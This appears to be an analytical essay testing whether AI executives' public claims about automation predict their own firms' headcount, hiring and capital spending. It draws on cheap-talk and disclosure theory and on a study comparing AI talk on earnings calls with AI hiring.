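# Do AI company executives' public claims about automation predict what their own firms do?

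## What executives claim and what can be checked

Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which all build and sell artificial intelligence (AI), often speak in public about how much human work it will take over. Governments, investors, students and other employers use those statements to guess what is coming, but the statements conflict. Storyboard18 reported that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. Sam Altman of OpenAI has since called his own earlier expectations of such losses "wrong", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*.

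The same executives run large workforces and decide how much to spend on computing. Their firms get the newest tools first and employ many engineers who can use them, so any effect of AI on staffing should appear there early. An outsider can compare the executives' public claims with what their firms later did and check whether the claims would have predicted it.

### Three kinds of claim

Some executives make forecasts about what AI will do to jobs in general. In a February 2026 interview with the Financial Times, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said he expected AI to automate most of the computer work of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff "within the next 12 to 18 months", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. The forecast doesn't commit Microsoft to anything. Suleyman could still be right if Microsoft doubled its legal department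 while law firms elsewhere shrank. The period he gave ends between February and August 2027, and his forecast will have to be checked against those professions across the economy.

A report on the firm is a claim about what AI already does inside the speaker's company. In Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote that AI now generates 75% of all new code at Google and that engineers approve it. Such a report is true or false when made, but outsiders rarely see the logs that could prove it. Later hiring is only indirect evidence.

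A plan for the firm is a claim about what the speaker's company will do, and it is the only kind of claim that the company's later conduct can directly confirm or refute. How well it can do so depends on the wording. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told employees in June 2025 that efficiency gains from AI would shrink the company's corporate workforce "in the next few years", as Fortune (2025) reported. He gave no number or end date, and he added that it was "hard to know exactly where this nets out". A larger corporate staff in 2026 would therefore not refute him, and even a smaller one in 2028 would fit his plan without showing that AI was the reason.

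Spending plans tend to be more specific. In February 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, said it would spend between $175 billion and $185 billion that year on servers, data centres and similar assets, Computer Weekly reported. Anyone can compare that range with Alphabet's accounts when the year is over.

### Where executives make them

Executives have the most freedom in interviews and essays. Staff memos are more closely tied to the business, since their readers are the people whose jobs are in question. Listed companies also hold quarterly earnings calls, where managers address investors and answer analysts' questions. At the start of Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, the head of investor relations warned that some remarks might be forward-looking, the legal term for statements about future plans or results, and that actual results "could differ materially". The most formal documents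 are the ones US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. They include the 10-K, an annual report, and the S-1, which a company files before it first sells shares to the public.

Listeners often turn one kind of claim into another. On the Alphabet call, finance chief Anat Ashkenazi said that coding agents (AI programs that carry out multi-step programming work) write about half of the company's code and that this helps engineers "do more and move faster with the current footprint". Computer Weekly took the remark as a sign that Alphabet need not add developers, but Ashkenazi was describing the firm's use of AI and did not announce a limit on hiring.

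### Why a share of code implies nothing definite about jobs

Google's stated share of new code generated by AI rose from 25% in 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). The 75% refers to one task, writing code, and does not mean that AI does three-quarters of a programmer's job.

A company's figure for the share of its code written with AI depends on what it counts. Google Research's earlier *AI in software engineering at Google* divided the characters developers accepted from AI suggestions by those characters plus the ones they typed by hand, leaving out pasted text. Under that rule, a developer who accepts 200 suggested characters and types 100 has written two-thirds of the code with AI, however much time the suggestion saved. Pichai's 2026 post gives no definition, so the newer figure may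 count something else. *Vibe Coding* (2026) classes such company figures as measures of volume or displacement, not of value per unit of developer time. One engineer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) worked at an organisation where AI-written code was on course to grow 45-fold, from four million lines a year to fifteen million a month, but he could not put a money value on it.

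Writing code also takes up only part of a developer's week. Developers in the field study *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) estimated that it took 29% of their time, with meetings, debugging and testing taking much of the rest. Developers in *Time Warp* (2025) put it at about 11%. The estimates in *Knowledge Activation* (2026) include 16% from two large surveys and more than 60% under a broad definition that counts debugging and refactoring. If the true figure is 11%, a tool that wrote every line perfectly would free 11% of the week.

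Code written with AI still has to be checked. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed engineering work at about 700 firms from 2021 to March 2026 and compared early adopters of AI tools with late adopters and non-adopters. After firms took up coding agents, lines of code rose by 30%. The number of finished pieces of work rose by an amount too small to tell from chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Code review was the bottleneck: reviews took longer, and reviewers asked for revisions more often. Agents have improved since the data end, so the gap may have narrowed. In *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), Demirer and colleagues also found smaller gains for finished projects and releases than for commits, the small saved changes that make up a project. Pichai described a similar gap at Google in June 2025, when he said that AI had a hand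 in roughly 30% of the company's code, that engineering speed was up about 10%, and that the company planned to hire more engineers.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026) conclude in *O-Ring Automation* that when tasks depend on one another, adding up the automated ones overstates how many workers will lose their jobs. In many jobs, every task must go well for the result to be worth anything, so their model multiplies the quality of the tasks together. Suppose a worker spends two hours on each of four tasks and does each at quality 1, so that output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If a machine takes over two tasks at the same quality, the worker has four hours for each of the others. If quality rises in proportion to time, output becomes 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. Even if the machine does its two tasks at quality 0.6, output is 1.44, and the worker is more valuable than before. Workers are protected in this way only while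 some of their tasks remain, however, and a firm has the strongest reason to automate the last one, since that removes a whole salary.

### Cheaper work can raise the demand for it

When each worker produces more, a firm may need fewer workers or more. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would lead people to burn more of it, because they would find new uses for cheaper power. Many people now apply the argument to labour. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas gives the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day and then learn to make ten. If customers still want ten calculators a day, the firm needs only one worker. If lower prices bring in many more customers, it may need more than ten.

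Whether the firm needs more or fewer workers depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If the price and the labour in each calculator both fall to a tenth, and the elasticity is a constant ε, sales grow by a factor of 10^ε and output per worker by a factor of 10, so the firm needs 10 × 10^(ε−1) workers. An elasticity of 0.5 leaves about three, an elasticity of 1 keeps all ten, and an elasticity of 1.5 calls for about 32. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) makes explicit the further condition that the technology must not be an easy substitute for the people, because if a machine can do the whole job, extra demand goes to machines.

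*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) calls it an empirical question whether software meets the first condition, and the evidence is mixed. Axios reported in 2026 that job openings for software engineers on the recruitment site Indeed were up by over 18% in a year when all openings fell by 4.3%. But Demirer and colleagues found many more new applications in software marketplaces and no matching rise in total use. AI companies are harder to interpret because their sales grow mainly from selling a new product, so they might hire quickly even if their own work had become no cheaper.

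### Records of conduct and what they leave out

Headcount, the number of people a company employs, is the simplest record, though private companies don't have to publish it as listed ones do. The total mixes occupations. Amazon had about 1.5 million employees at the time of Jassy's memo, according to CBS News' *Amazon CEO says AI agents will soon reduce company's corporate workforce*, including warehouse workers, whom his plan did not cover. Headcount also omits contractors and jumps when a company buys another.

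Total headcount can stay steady while the mix of hires changes, so the junior share, the proportion of entry-level people among hires, staff or job postings, needs to be tracked separately. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used data from the largest US payroll software provider and found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. More experienced workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. Few firms publish their junior share, so researchers infer it from ages or job titles. A hiring freeze for any reason also lowers the junior share of staff, because existing employees gain seniority and no new junior staff join.

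Job postings show which occupations a firm plans to hire for before it hires. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues used nearly all online US vacancies from 2010 to 2018 and found that workplaces whose tasks suited the AI of the time cut their hiring for non-AI jobs as they adopted it. But postings don't measure hires directly, since one advertisement may fill fifty jobs and another none.

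Researchers can use résumés from sites such as LinkedIn to track arrivals, departures and job titles, even at private companies, but the results depend on people keeping their profiles current and describing their work accurately. The choice of record also affects how small a change researchers can detect. Chen and Stratton counted all staff from LinkedIn and engineers from activity on an engineering analytics platform, and found no significant effect of AI agents on either count. The LinkedIn data could rule out a fall of more than 2.9%, but the platform data could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%.

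Capital spending, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. It is large, audited and hard to fake, but it is weak evidence of automation inside the firm because much of the equipment serves customers. Google, for example, expected just over half of its 2026 investment in machine-learning computing to go to its cloud business. The annual figure also leaves out some of what a firm has promised to spend. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reported $1.08 trillion of future commitments in an Alphabet filing, some running past 2031.

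### Counterfactual headcount

A more basic difficulty remains even when the records are perfect. A fast-growing firm can automate much of its work and still hire. Take an invented company over three years:

| | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 million | $500 million | +400% |
| Staff | 1,000 | 3,000 | +200% |
| Staff per $1 million of revenue | 10 | 6 | −40% |

Suppose its chief executive had claimed that AI would do a large part of the company's work. Testing that claim requires the counterfactual headcount, the number of people the firm would have employed at the same output without AI. Neither the 2,000 extra employees a critic might cite nor the 40% fall in staff per dollar a supporter might cite provides that number. At the old ratio, the company would have employed 5,000 people instead of 3,000. That difference may not all be due to AI, because growing firms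 usually need fewer people per dollar anyway, since one payroll department or one piece of software can serve many more customers. If the company would have needed 3,000 people without AI, then AI did not reduce its headcount. If it would have needed 4,000, AI reduced its headcount by 1,000.

Revenue is also a poor measure of output. If the company doubled its prices, it sold only two and a half times as much as before with three times the staff, so staff per unit sold rose by 20%. If it halved its prices, it sold ten times as much, and staff per unit fell by 70%. The product mix can also mislead. If $200 million of the final revenue came from a licensing deal that needs 50 people, the other 2,950 brought in $300 million, which is 9.8 people per million dollars and almost no improvement.

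Real company accounts have the same ambiguity. Alphabet (2025) reports that quarterly revenue rose 16% to $102.3 billion between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, while the number of employees rose 5% to 190,167. Staff per dollar of revenue therefore fell by about 10%. These figures can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of advertising prices or the faster growth of the cloud business.

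The counterfactual headcount also assumes the same output, though without AI the firm might have been smaller. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found that AI strongly replaced labour in individual tasks, but total employment changed little because the firms that adopted it grew and needed more workers. The counterfactual headcount measures labour saved, and it can be far above the actual headcount at a firm where no one has lost a job to AI.

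### A test of predictive value

Outsiders can seldom estimate well how many people a firm would have employed without automation. They can more easily test whether adding an executive's claim improves a forecast of the firm's conduct based on its size, growth and past hiring.

A forecaster can test executives' claims about automation by checking whether they improve predictions of headcount. Suppose a firm employs 10,000 people and has grown about 8% a year. At that rate it would have 10,800 by next December, but the chief executive announces that AI will let the firm hold its staff at 10,000. If the year ends at 10,100, the forecast from past growth was off by 700 and the claim by 100. If it ends at 10,750, the forecast was off by 50 and the claim by 750. A single firm proves little, because a lost order or a rival's collapse might also change its hiring. Over many firms and years, the forecaster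 can compare the average error with and without the claims. The baseline has to include everything public before the executive spoke, or the test will credit the claim with predicting layoffs that the firm had already announced.

A claim can pass this test without being true. If firms whose executives boast of automation regularly go on to hire faster than their history suggests, forecasters can treat the boast as a sign of growth. An accurate claim can fail the test if the trend already made the outcome predictable. Passing also doesn't show that AI caused the outcome. Sophia Velastegui, a former chief AI officer at Microsoft, told Axios that AI "costs a lot of money" and that layoffs can offset the expense. An executive facing that expense could announce that AI will shrink the staff, then cut jobs before AI has taken over any of the work.

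## Why executives may exaggerate or play down automation

A forecaster who knows what an executive stands to gain from a claim can better judge how informative it is. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how listeners should treat claims from a speaker who knows more than they do and has a stake in what they believe. The answer depends largely on what the speaker would lose by making a false claim and on who else is listening.

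### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and that listeners can't directly check. Economic forecasts come close to this. Suleyman lost nothing by predicting that AI would soon automate most of lawyers' computer work, and nobody could check the prediction at the time.

Cheap talk carries no information if every speaker wants listeners to believe the same thing whatever the truth. A game theory lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a firm that asks job applicants how good they are, and all of them say they are good. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) explains that cleverer wording doesn't help, because if one answer led to a higher wage than another, every applicant would give it, and the employer would end up paying everyone the same.

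An executive who always wants listeners to believe in AI as much as possible is in the same position as the applicants. But many executives have reason to limit their exaggeration, since a customer who buys on an inflated promise may cancel. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel worked out how much information a speaker with a limited bias can convey.

Suppose an executive knows the share t of the firm's work that AI can do. An investor knows only that t is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The executive makes a claim, and the investor then makes an estimate y. The investor's loss is (y − t)², so the investor wants y to equal t. The executive's loss is (y − t − b)², so the executive wants the estimate to be too high by b. Both know b.

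The executive cannot credibly report t exactly. If the investor believed every figure, an executive with t = 0.30 and b = 0.05 would say 0.35. The investor would expect this, so exact figures would no longer be informative. The executive can still convey some information by saying only which of several ranges t falls in, and the investor then takes the middle of that range as the estimate.

This works only if the executive never wants to name the wrong range. An executive whose t lies exactly on the line between two ranges must find the two claims equally attractive, so the executive's preferred estimate, t + b, must lie halfway between the ranges' midpoints. If the ranges had the same length, the halfway point would be t, and the executive would name the upper range. The upper range therefore has to be longer by 4b, which raises its midpoint by 2b and moves the halfway point up by b, to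 t + b.

Each range is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the lowest has length d, the lengths add up to Nd + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since d must be positive, N ranges are possible only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1. With b = 0.05, that expression is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the executive can make at most three distinguishable claims. With three ranges, the lowest has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.13, and the other two are about 0.33 and 0.53 long.

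| What the executive says | True share of work AI can do | Investor's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "A little" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "A fair amount" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "A great deal" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The highest claim is the vaguest, which keeps executives from exaggerating when a lower claim is true. An executive whose true figure is 0.45 would like the investor to believe 0.50. Saying "a fair amount" leads the investor to an estimate 0.20 below that target, while saying "a great deal" leads to one 0.23 above it, so the executive tells the truth. Even with claims this coarse, the investor's average squared error is about a fifth of what it would be with no claim at all.

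As the executive's bias, b, increases, the investor can learn less from the executive's claims. Once b reaches 1/12, only two distinct claims are possible, and once it reaches 1/4, the investor learns nothing. At any level of bias, the model also allows an outcome in which the investor ignores everything the executive says. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the original proof, and the theorem still holds.

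If the executive wants the estimate to be too low, the cut-offs move to 0.53 and 0.87, and "a little" becomes the vague claim, covering everything from 0 to 0.53. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, works through an example with this bias, and his ranges also shrink as the truth rises. An assurance that AI will barely affect staffing, from an executive who wants to reassure people, should therefore be given as wide a margin as a promise of total transformation from one who wants investment. Claims that go against the speaker's bias are more precise. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9*, makes the same point about companies, which in this model give more precise information when they perform badly.

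Two of the model's assumptions fit AI executives poorly. The first is that the listener knows the direction and size of the speaker's bias. An outsider often can't tell whether an executive wants to excite investors or reassure staff that day. The second is that the speaker knows the truth. An executive may know what AI does inside the firm, but nobody knows what it will do to law or accounting in five years, so even an unbiased forecast about the economy can be badly wrong.

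Executives' comparisons may be more trustworthy than their numerical estimates. Sobel describes a result by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh in which a speaker who can't credibly say how large either of two quantities is can still credibly say which is larger. By that logic, an executive's claim that AI will change programming sooner than sales may be more credible than a claim that it will change programming by 80%. The result assumes the speaker has no stake in the ranking, but a company that mainly sells coding tools does.

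### Speakers with two audiences

When executives speak to investors, other groups usually hear them too. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who makes the same claim to two groups and wants something different from each. The model has two possible truths. For each truth and each audience, a number gives what the speaker gains if that audience believes the truth instead of the lie. The number is negative when the speaker would rather that audience believed the lie.

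In a hypothetical case within their framework, an executive wants investors to think AI will do much of the firm's work and staff to think it will do little.

| The truth | Gain from honesty with investors | Gain from honesty with staff | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do much of the work | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| AI will do little of it | −2 | +3 | +1 |

If the executive spoke privately to investors, they would exaggerate whenever AI will do little, so investors can't believe a claim that it will do much. If they spoke privately to staff, they would play AI down whenever it will do much. In public, the executive does better by telling the truth in both cases, because either lie would do them more harm with one audience than good with the other. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, and their example is a firm that wants a high credit rating from bond-raters and low wage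 demands from a union.

A second audience can also make an otherwise honest speaker unreliable. If an executive gained 1 from being honest with staff, whatever the truth, staff could believe a private briefing. But if the investors described above are also listening, honesty about a disappointing AI project leaves the executive 1 worse off overall, so staff, like investors, learn nothing from the public statement. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion.

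Smith's lecture describes a related model by Frank Gigler (1994), in which a company must sell shares to raise money while a competitor decides how much to produce. The manager wants investors to think demand is strong and the competitor to think it is weak. Neither would learn anything about demand from a private message, but a public message can tell both that demand falls within a broad range, if the company needs to raise neither too little nor too much. In the laboratory experiments in Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, speakers conveyed more information in games where the theory allows honest talk, and adding a second audience changed what they conveyed to the first.

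An executive's remarks on an earnings call reach staff, competitors and journalists as well as shareholders. Having several audiences makes the remarks somewhat more credible only when those audiences want to hear opposing things.

### Selective reports and silence

An auditor could check a company's reports on its own use of AI against its records, so the theory of cheap talk doesn't quite fit. Economists treat such cases as disclosure, in which the manager can stay silent but can't lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers the case in between, where lying is possible but penalized. Most reports on the firm probably belong there, because misleading shareholders carries legal risk.

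If disclosure is free and everyone knows that the manager has the information, others can infer from silence that the news is bad. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains this with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 show their grades, the silent students average 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 does better by showing theirs. The silent average then drops to 2.45, so more students show their grades, until only those with the lowest grades have nothing to gain.

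Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that this process stops when disclosure has a cost, such as an audit or the use a competitor could make of the facts. Suppose the share of work that AI saves is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, investors value the company in proportion to that share, and disclosure costs the equivalent of 0.1. The company then publishes any figure above 0.2 and withholds any figure below it. Investors value a silent company at 0.1, the average of the figures it might be hiding, and a company with exactly 0.2 is also worth 0.1 after the cost of disclosure.

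Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that competitors couldn't use. In Smith's version, investors don't know whether a manager has any information, so they can't tell a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news. If there is a 50% chance that a company never measured its savings from AI, and those savings are equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, a company that did measure them publishes only figures above about 0.41.

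Dye's model seems closer to the AI case, because some firms haven't measured the effect. The engineer in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* could not put a money value on his organisation's AI-written code. Forecasters should expect published figures on internal use to make the companies that publish them look good, but treat a missing figure as only mildly bad news. They should also notice which measure a company picked. A firm that publishes its share of AI-written code, but no figure for labour saved, may have looked at both. Smith cites research by Ian Gow and colleagues, who found that managers on conference calls sometimes refuse to answer questions about specific amounts, places or times.

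Smith reports that Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that managers forecast bad news more often than these models can explain. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they stay silent.

### Costly signals

Listeners can also learn from what a speaker gives up. In Michael Spence's 1973 model, employers might pay graduates more even if college taught them nothing, because able students find a degree easier to earn. If the wage premium is large enough to attract them but too small to attract other students, a degree identifies the able ones. An act that is equally hard for everyone would not separate the two groups in this way.

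A hiring freeze is good evidence of automation only if a company without working AI would lose more from the freeze than it would gain from investors' reaction. Suppose a freeze raises a company's value by $50 million because investors take it as proof that AI is doing the work. The freeze costs $20 million in lost output if AI really is doing the work and $80 million if it isn't, so only a company with working AI will freeze hiring. If the gain in value rises to $100 million, both kinds of company will freeze hiring, and the freeze is no longer evidence of automation. A company that hired too many people in a boom loses almost nothing from a freeze, so it can also get the gain without any AI.

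Wen and Guo (2026), in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, apply Spence's argument to claims by Chinese listed companies. Generative AI lets any firm write a sophisticated account of its AI strategy for almost nothing, so such accounts no longer distinguish firms that have the technology from those that don't. Wen and Guo compare companies' claims with their patents, hiring of AI specialists and computing purchases, which are harder to fake. For firms that sell AI, those records mainly show that the company expects to sell a lot of it, and are weak evidence of whether it will need fewer employees.

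### What executives want from each audience

Investors usually reward large claims. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Allbirds’ 600% stock surge...*, describes a shoe company whose shares rose 600% after it made a vague announcement in April 2026 that it would turn to AI. He argues that the expected gains from such claims far exceed the expected penalties, partly because independent checks are rare. If executives exaggerate for this reason, companies should talk more about AI when they need money, without a matching rise in AI staff or spending.

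Business customers want software that does a lot of work, which encourages sellers to make bigger claims. Yet the manager who buys the software often has a team that fears it, and a seller may prefer to tell that team that the product will help them. A forecaster could compare what a company tells finance chiefs with what it says at public conferences. Pricing is better evidence. Sobel notes that a firm can signal quality by offering a warranty, and an AI company that charges only for completed tasks takes a similar risk, since it loses money if it has exaggerated. The seller's own staffing is also evidence, since a company that sells AI support agents while expanding its human support team is not yet acting on its own claims.

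Executives have conflicting motives when they talk to staff about automation. Managers who fear resignations will play it down, while managers about to negotiate pay gain if employees think software could replace them. Managers may also prefer to say nothing definite. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who knows which of two employees will be promoted and wants both to stay. If each employee thinks her chances are good enough, the boss does best by not revealing the choice. An executive who says that AI will shrink the workforce without saying which teams may be doing the same. A memo sent just before pay talks or just after many departures would be some evidence of the motive, as would a leaked memo that differs from the company's public statements.

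A chief executive who predicts that AI will end entry-level jobs may attract experienced AI researchers who want to join a company they think is about to change the world, but may put off new graduates. If the company's campus recruiters described the future of junior work differently from the chief executive in the same season, that would be evidence that recruiting shapes their claims. If the company cut its entry-level job advertisements soon after the prediction, that would suggest the chief executive was sincere.

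Smith separates news that is good for one firm only from news that is good for its whole market, and what an executive wants competitors to believe depends on which kind it is. A laboratory with a private lead gains by announcing it, since competitors may give up and investors will be pleased. A laboratory that discovers any competent firm could automate insurance claims with existing models has reason to keep quiet, because an announcement would invite others in. Boasting about a company's own model while giving few details about which uses save labour would fit both motives.

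When speaking to legislators, an executive who fears regulation or a competition case will play down job losses, while one who wants public money, electricity or rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow will stress how powerful the technology is. Lobbying records can help identify these motives. If a company warns of mass unemployment in speeches but lobbies against every measure meant to deal with it, the warning probably serves some other purpose.

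When executives address the general public, their motive is mostly to reassure. Tech Brew linked the industry's more optimistic tone in 2026 to worsening public opinion of AI, and quoted an MIT economist who told the Wall Street Journal that it is "simply bad business" to say your product will destroy the economy. If so, executives' public statements should track opinion polls more closely than employment figures.

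### Softer warnings before a share sale

OpenAI and Anthropic both spent part of 2026 preparing to list their shares, and in the same period their leaders began to sound less alarmed about jobs. Business Chief's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs Reverse Stance on AI Layoffs* links the two, arguing that pension funds and asset managers like predictable growth, and that a company that seems likely to cause mass unemployment could attract antitrust scrutiny that complicates its listing. If that is right, investors, legislators, staff and the public all wanted to hear the softer message, so none of them had an incentive to challenge it.

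The article overstates the reversal, however. It says that Altman and Amodei both now acknowledge their predictions were incorrect, but it quotes only Altman saying so. He had expected more entry-level white-collar jobs to be gone by now and was "delighted to be wrong". It quotes Amodei as saying that when AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time. That is compatible with his earlier warning, and Tech Brew noted that he has still not ruled out "enduring job loss".

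Another explanation for the change in executives' claims is that the evidence changed. Business Chief cites the Yale Budget Lab, which found no notable change in unemployment by occupation through May 2026, despite more than 115,000 layoffs in the technology sector. Tech Brew cites a study by Ramp and Revelio Labs in which the firms that spent most on AI were adding staff faster than slower adopters. Executives who were not taking an AI company public also changed their views. According to EY-Parthenon, the share of chief executives who expected AI to reduce headcount fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 24% in December 2025.

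That survey only partly supports the reply. The share of chief executives who held the surveyed opinion had already halved by the end of 2025, but Amodei's tone changed in May 2026, when a stock market listing was much nearer. Altman, however, withdrew a prediction about the present that had plainly failed, which he could have done without a hidden motive. If executives returned to their old warnings once the shares were trading, without new evidence on jobs, that would strongly support the sales explanation. So would a company softening its forecasts about the economy while privately cutting its own plans for junior hiring.

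### Sales talk or statements against interest

Critics have the opposite suspicion about the original warnings, that they serve as advertising. Saying that AI will eliminate half of entry-level office jobs implies that it can do that work, which would be a good reason to buy it or invest in it.

The usual reply to the claim that warnings about automation are advertising is that a sensible advertiser would avoid them, because they frighten the public and give legislators a reason to intervene. Lawyers call a remark that damages the person who makes it a statement against interest. US courts sometimes admit such remarks despite the usual rule against hearsay, on the theory that people seldom say harmful things about themselves unless they believe them.

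An executive's warning of large job losses is strong evidence that the executive believes it only if believers are much more likely than non-believers to issue it. Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an executive believes large job losses are coming. If 80% of believers would issue the warning, and 70% of non-believers would do so for the publicity, hearing it raises the probability only to 53%. If issuing the warning is so damaging that only 30% of believers and 5% of non-believers would do it, the probability rises to 86%.

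The warnings of AI executives probably fall between these cases. Public hostility falls on every AI company, so the one that speaks bears only part of the harm but may keep much of the credit for candour. Regulation can also help a large company if smaller competitors struggle to comply. A warning is more harmful to a firm that is about to sell shares or that legislators have singled out, so a warning made then deserves more weight than the same words two years earlier.

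Even a sincere claim about the economy may not predict what the speaker's own firm does. Amodei could believe everything he says about entry-level jobs across the economy and still hire hundreds of graduates. Executives' admissions about their own firms are more useful to a forecaster, especially when the firm spends money to act on them. Tech Brew reports that Ford is rehiring engineers to fix quality problems that automation couldn't solve. This does nothing for Ford's reputation, and Ford has to pay the engineers' salaries.

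## Studies that compare earnings-call talk with investment and hiring

Cases like Ford's show that a company's conduct can contradict its announcements, but not how often that happens. Earnings calls allow a wider test because thousands of listed companies hold one every quarter, and researchers can compare the transcripts with what each company did next. Much of this research separates "AI talk", how much and how firmly a company speaks about its AI investment, from "AI walk", what outsiders can see the company do. Researchers usually measure AI walk by the share of a company's staff who work in AI jobs.

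*AI Washing* (Li, 2025) makes the most detailed comparison of earnings-call talk with investment and hiring. AI washing means exaggerating or falsely claiming the use of AI, investment in it, or its role in a decision such as a layoff. The paper covers only claims about investment. If those claims are sincere, a company that talks more about its AI work should soon employ more people who do that work.

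### How Li measures talk and walk

Li used the prepared remarks that open each call and left out analysts' questions, because the remarks contain what managers chose to say. Companies' vocabulary for AI changes quickly, so Li trained a language program on each year's transcripts and took the 100 terms it placed closest to "AI" that year. Terms for generative AI became prominent in 2023.

ChatGPT then answered eight questions about each passage that contained these terms. Li kept a passage only if the answers indicated that the company was investing in AI at the time, without an outside partner, and needed AI skills from its employees. A company's talk score is the number of AI terms in the remaining passages as a percentage of all the words in the remarks, with terms closer to "AI" weighted more heavily. One standard deviation of this score, a typical distance from the average, is a little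 over one AI term for every 2,000 words. The score was zero in at least 75% of the company-quarters studied.

To measure AI walk, Li used résumé data from Revelio Labs, a company that collects employment histories. Li counted a job as an AI job if its description contained at least one of that year's AI terms. On average, 0.39% of a company's positions were AI jobs, and in half of all cases the share was 0.04% or less.

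The sample has 721 listed US companies and 20,135 firm-quarters (one company in one quarter) from the start of 2016 to mid-2024. Every company had at least 100 employees in the data and had spoken about AI at least once. Li left out the information and technology industries, so the results may not apply to firms that sell AI.

Li compared the two scores with patents. When a company's share of AI staff rose, it later filed more AI patents, and those patents were more valuable and received more citations. But companies filed slightly fewer AI patents when they talked more about AI.

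### Comparing a company with itself

A company that often mentions AI may differ from one that rarely does in many ways unrelated to what it said last quarter. In Li's wider data on 2,094 companies, one large difference is size. Companies that employed AI staff at some point had about four times the typical sales of those that never did, and companies that talked about AI were also larger than those that didn't.

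Economists deal with this problem by using firm fixed effects. The method gives each company its own constant in the statistical model, which has the same result as subtracting the company's own average from each of its figures. Two invented companies illustrate the difference:

| | AI mentions per call | AI share of staff a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, first year | 8 | 3.0% |
| Bank, second year | 12 | 3.0% |
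| Furniture maker, first year | 1 | 0.5% |
| Furniture maker, second year | 5 | 0.5% |

Pooling the four rows gives an estimate of 0.27 percentage points more AI staff for each extra mention, because the bank has both more mentions and more AI staff. A model with firm fixed effects uses only each company's departures from its own average. Both companies made four more mentions in the second year and neither added any AI staff, so the estimated effect of talk is zero.

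Li's real data show much the same pattern as the invented data. The next table gives the change in AI walk, in standard deviations, after a one-standard-deviation rise in AI talk. The bottom row is the sum of the estimates for all eight quarters that Li tested.

| Quarters after the talk | Comparing different firms | Same firm, whole period | Same firm, before 2019 | Same firm, after 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
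| 1 | 0.034 | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.113 | −0.002 | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| 8 | 0.116 | 0.003 | 0.042 | 0.002 |
| All eight | 0.67 | 0.002 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

The total of 0.67 in the first column corresponds to about 0.8 percentage points of staff, twice the average company's total share of AI staff. Someone could therefore guess from two companies' calls alone which one employed more AI specialists. But when a company talked about AI more than it usually did, its AI staff didn't grow afterwards. The estimates are precise enough to rule out all but tiny effects. For any single quarter, any rise would be at most about 0.02 percentage points, or two people in a company of 10,000.

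A forecaster who already knows a company's usual share of AI staff learns nothing more from an earnings call with a lot of AI talk. That usual share is itself a very good guide. When Li gave each company its own constant, the model explained 93% of the variation in AI walk, up from 27%.

Splitting the results by period complicates this conclusion. Before 2019, companies that started talking more about AI did go on to add AI staff. This result is based on 3,551 firm-quarters, compared with 8,832 for the later period, and because the model needs eight quarters of earlier calls, the earliest outcomes it can use are from 2018. Li attributes the change to a growing gap between rhetoric and action, but companies may also have become able to use AI without hiring specialists. A retailer whose existing programmers build a system on a rented language model may describe the project sincerely and still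 add no one whose job description mentions AI.

Li also used a narrower measure of AI walk, the hiring of people named as inventors on AI patents. After companies talked more about AI, they employed slightly fewer of these inventors, again when each company is compared with itself.

### Reports on current work and plans for later

The July 2025 paper covers companies' statements about AI work they already have under way. A company that hired its AI team last year and describes it today is telling the truth, even if the team never grows. The lack of a link between talk and later hiring is therefore weak evidence that these companies misled anyone.

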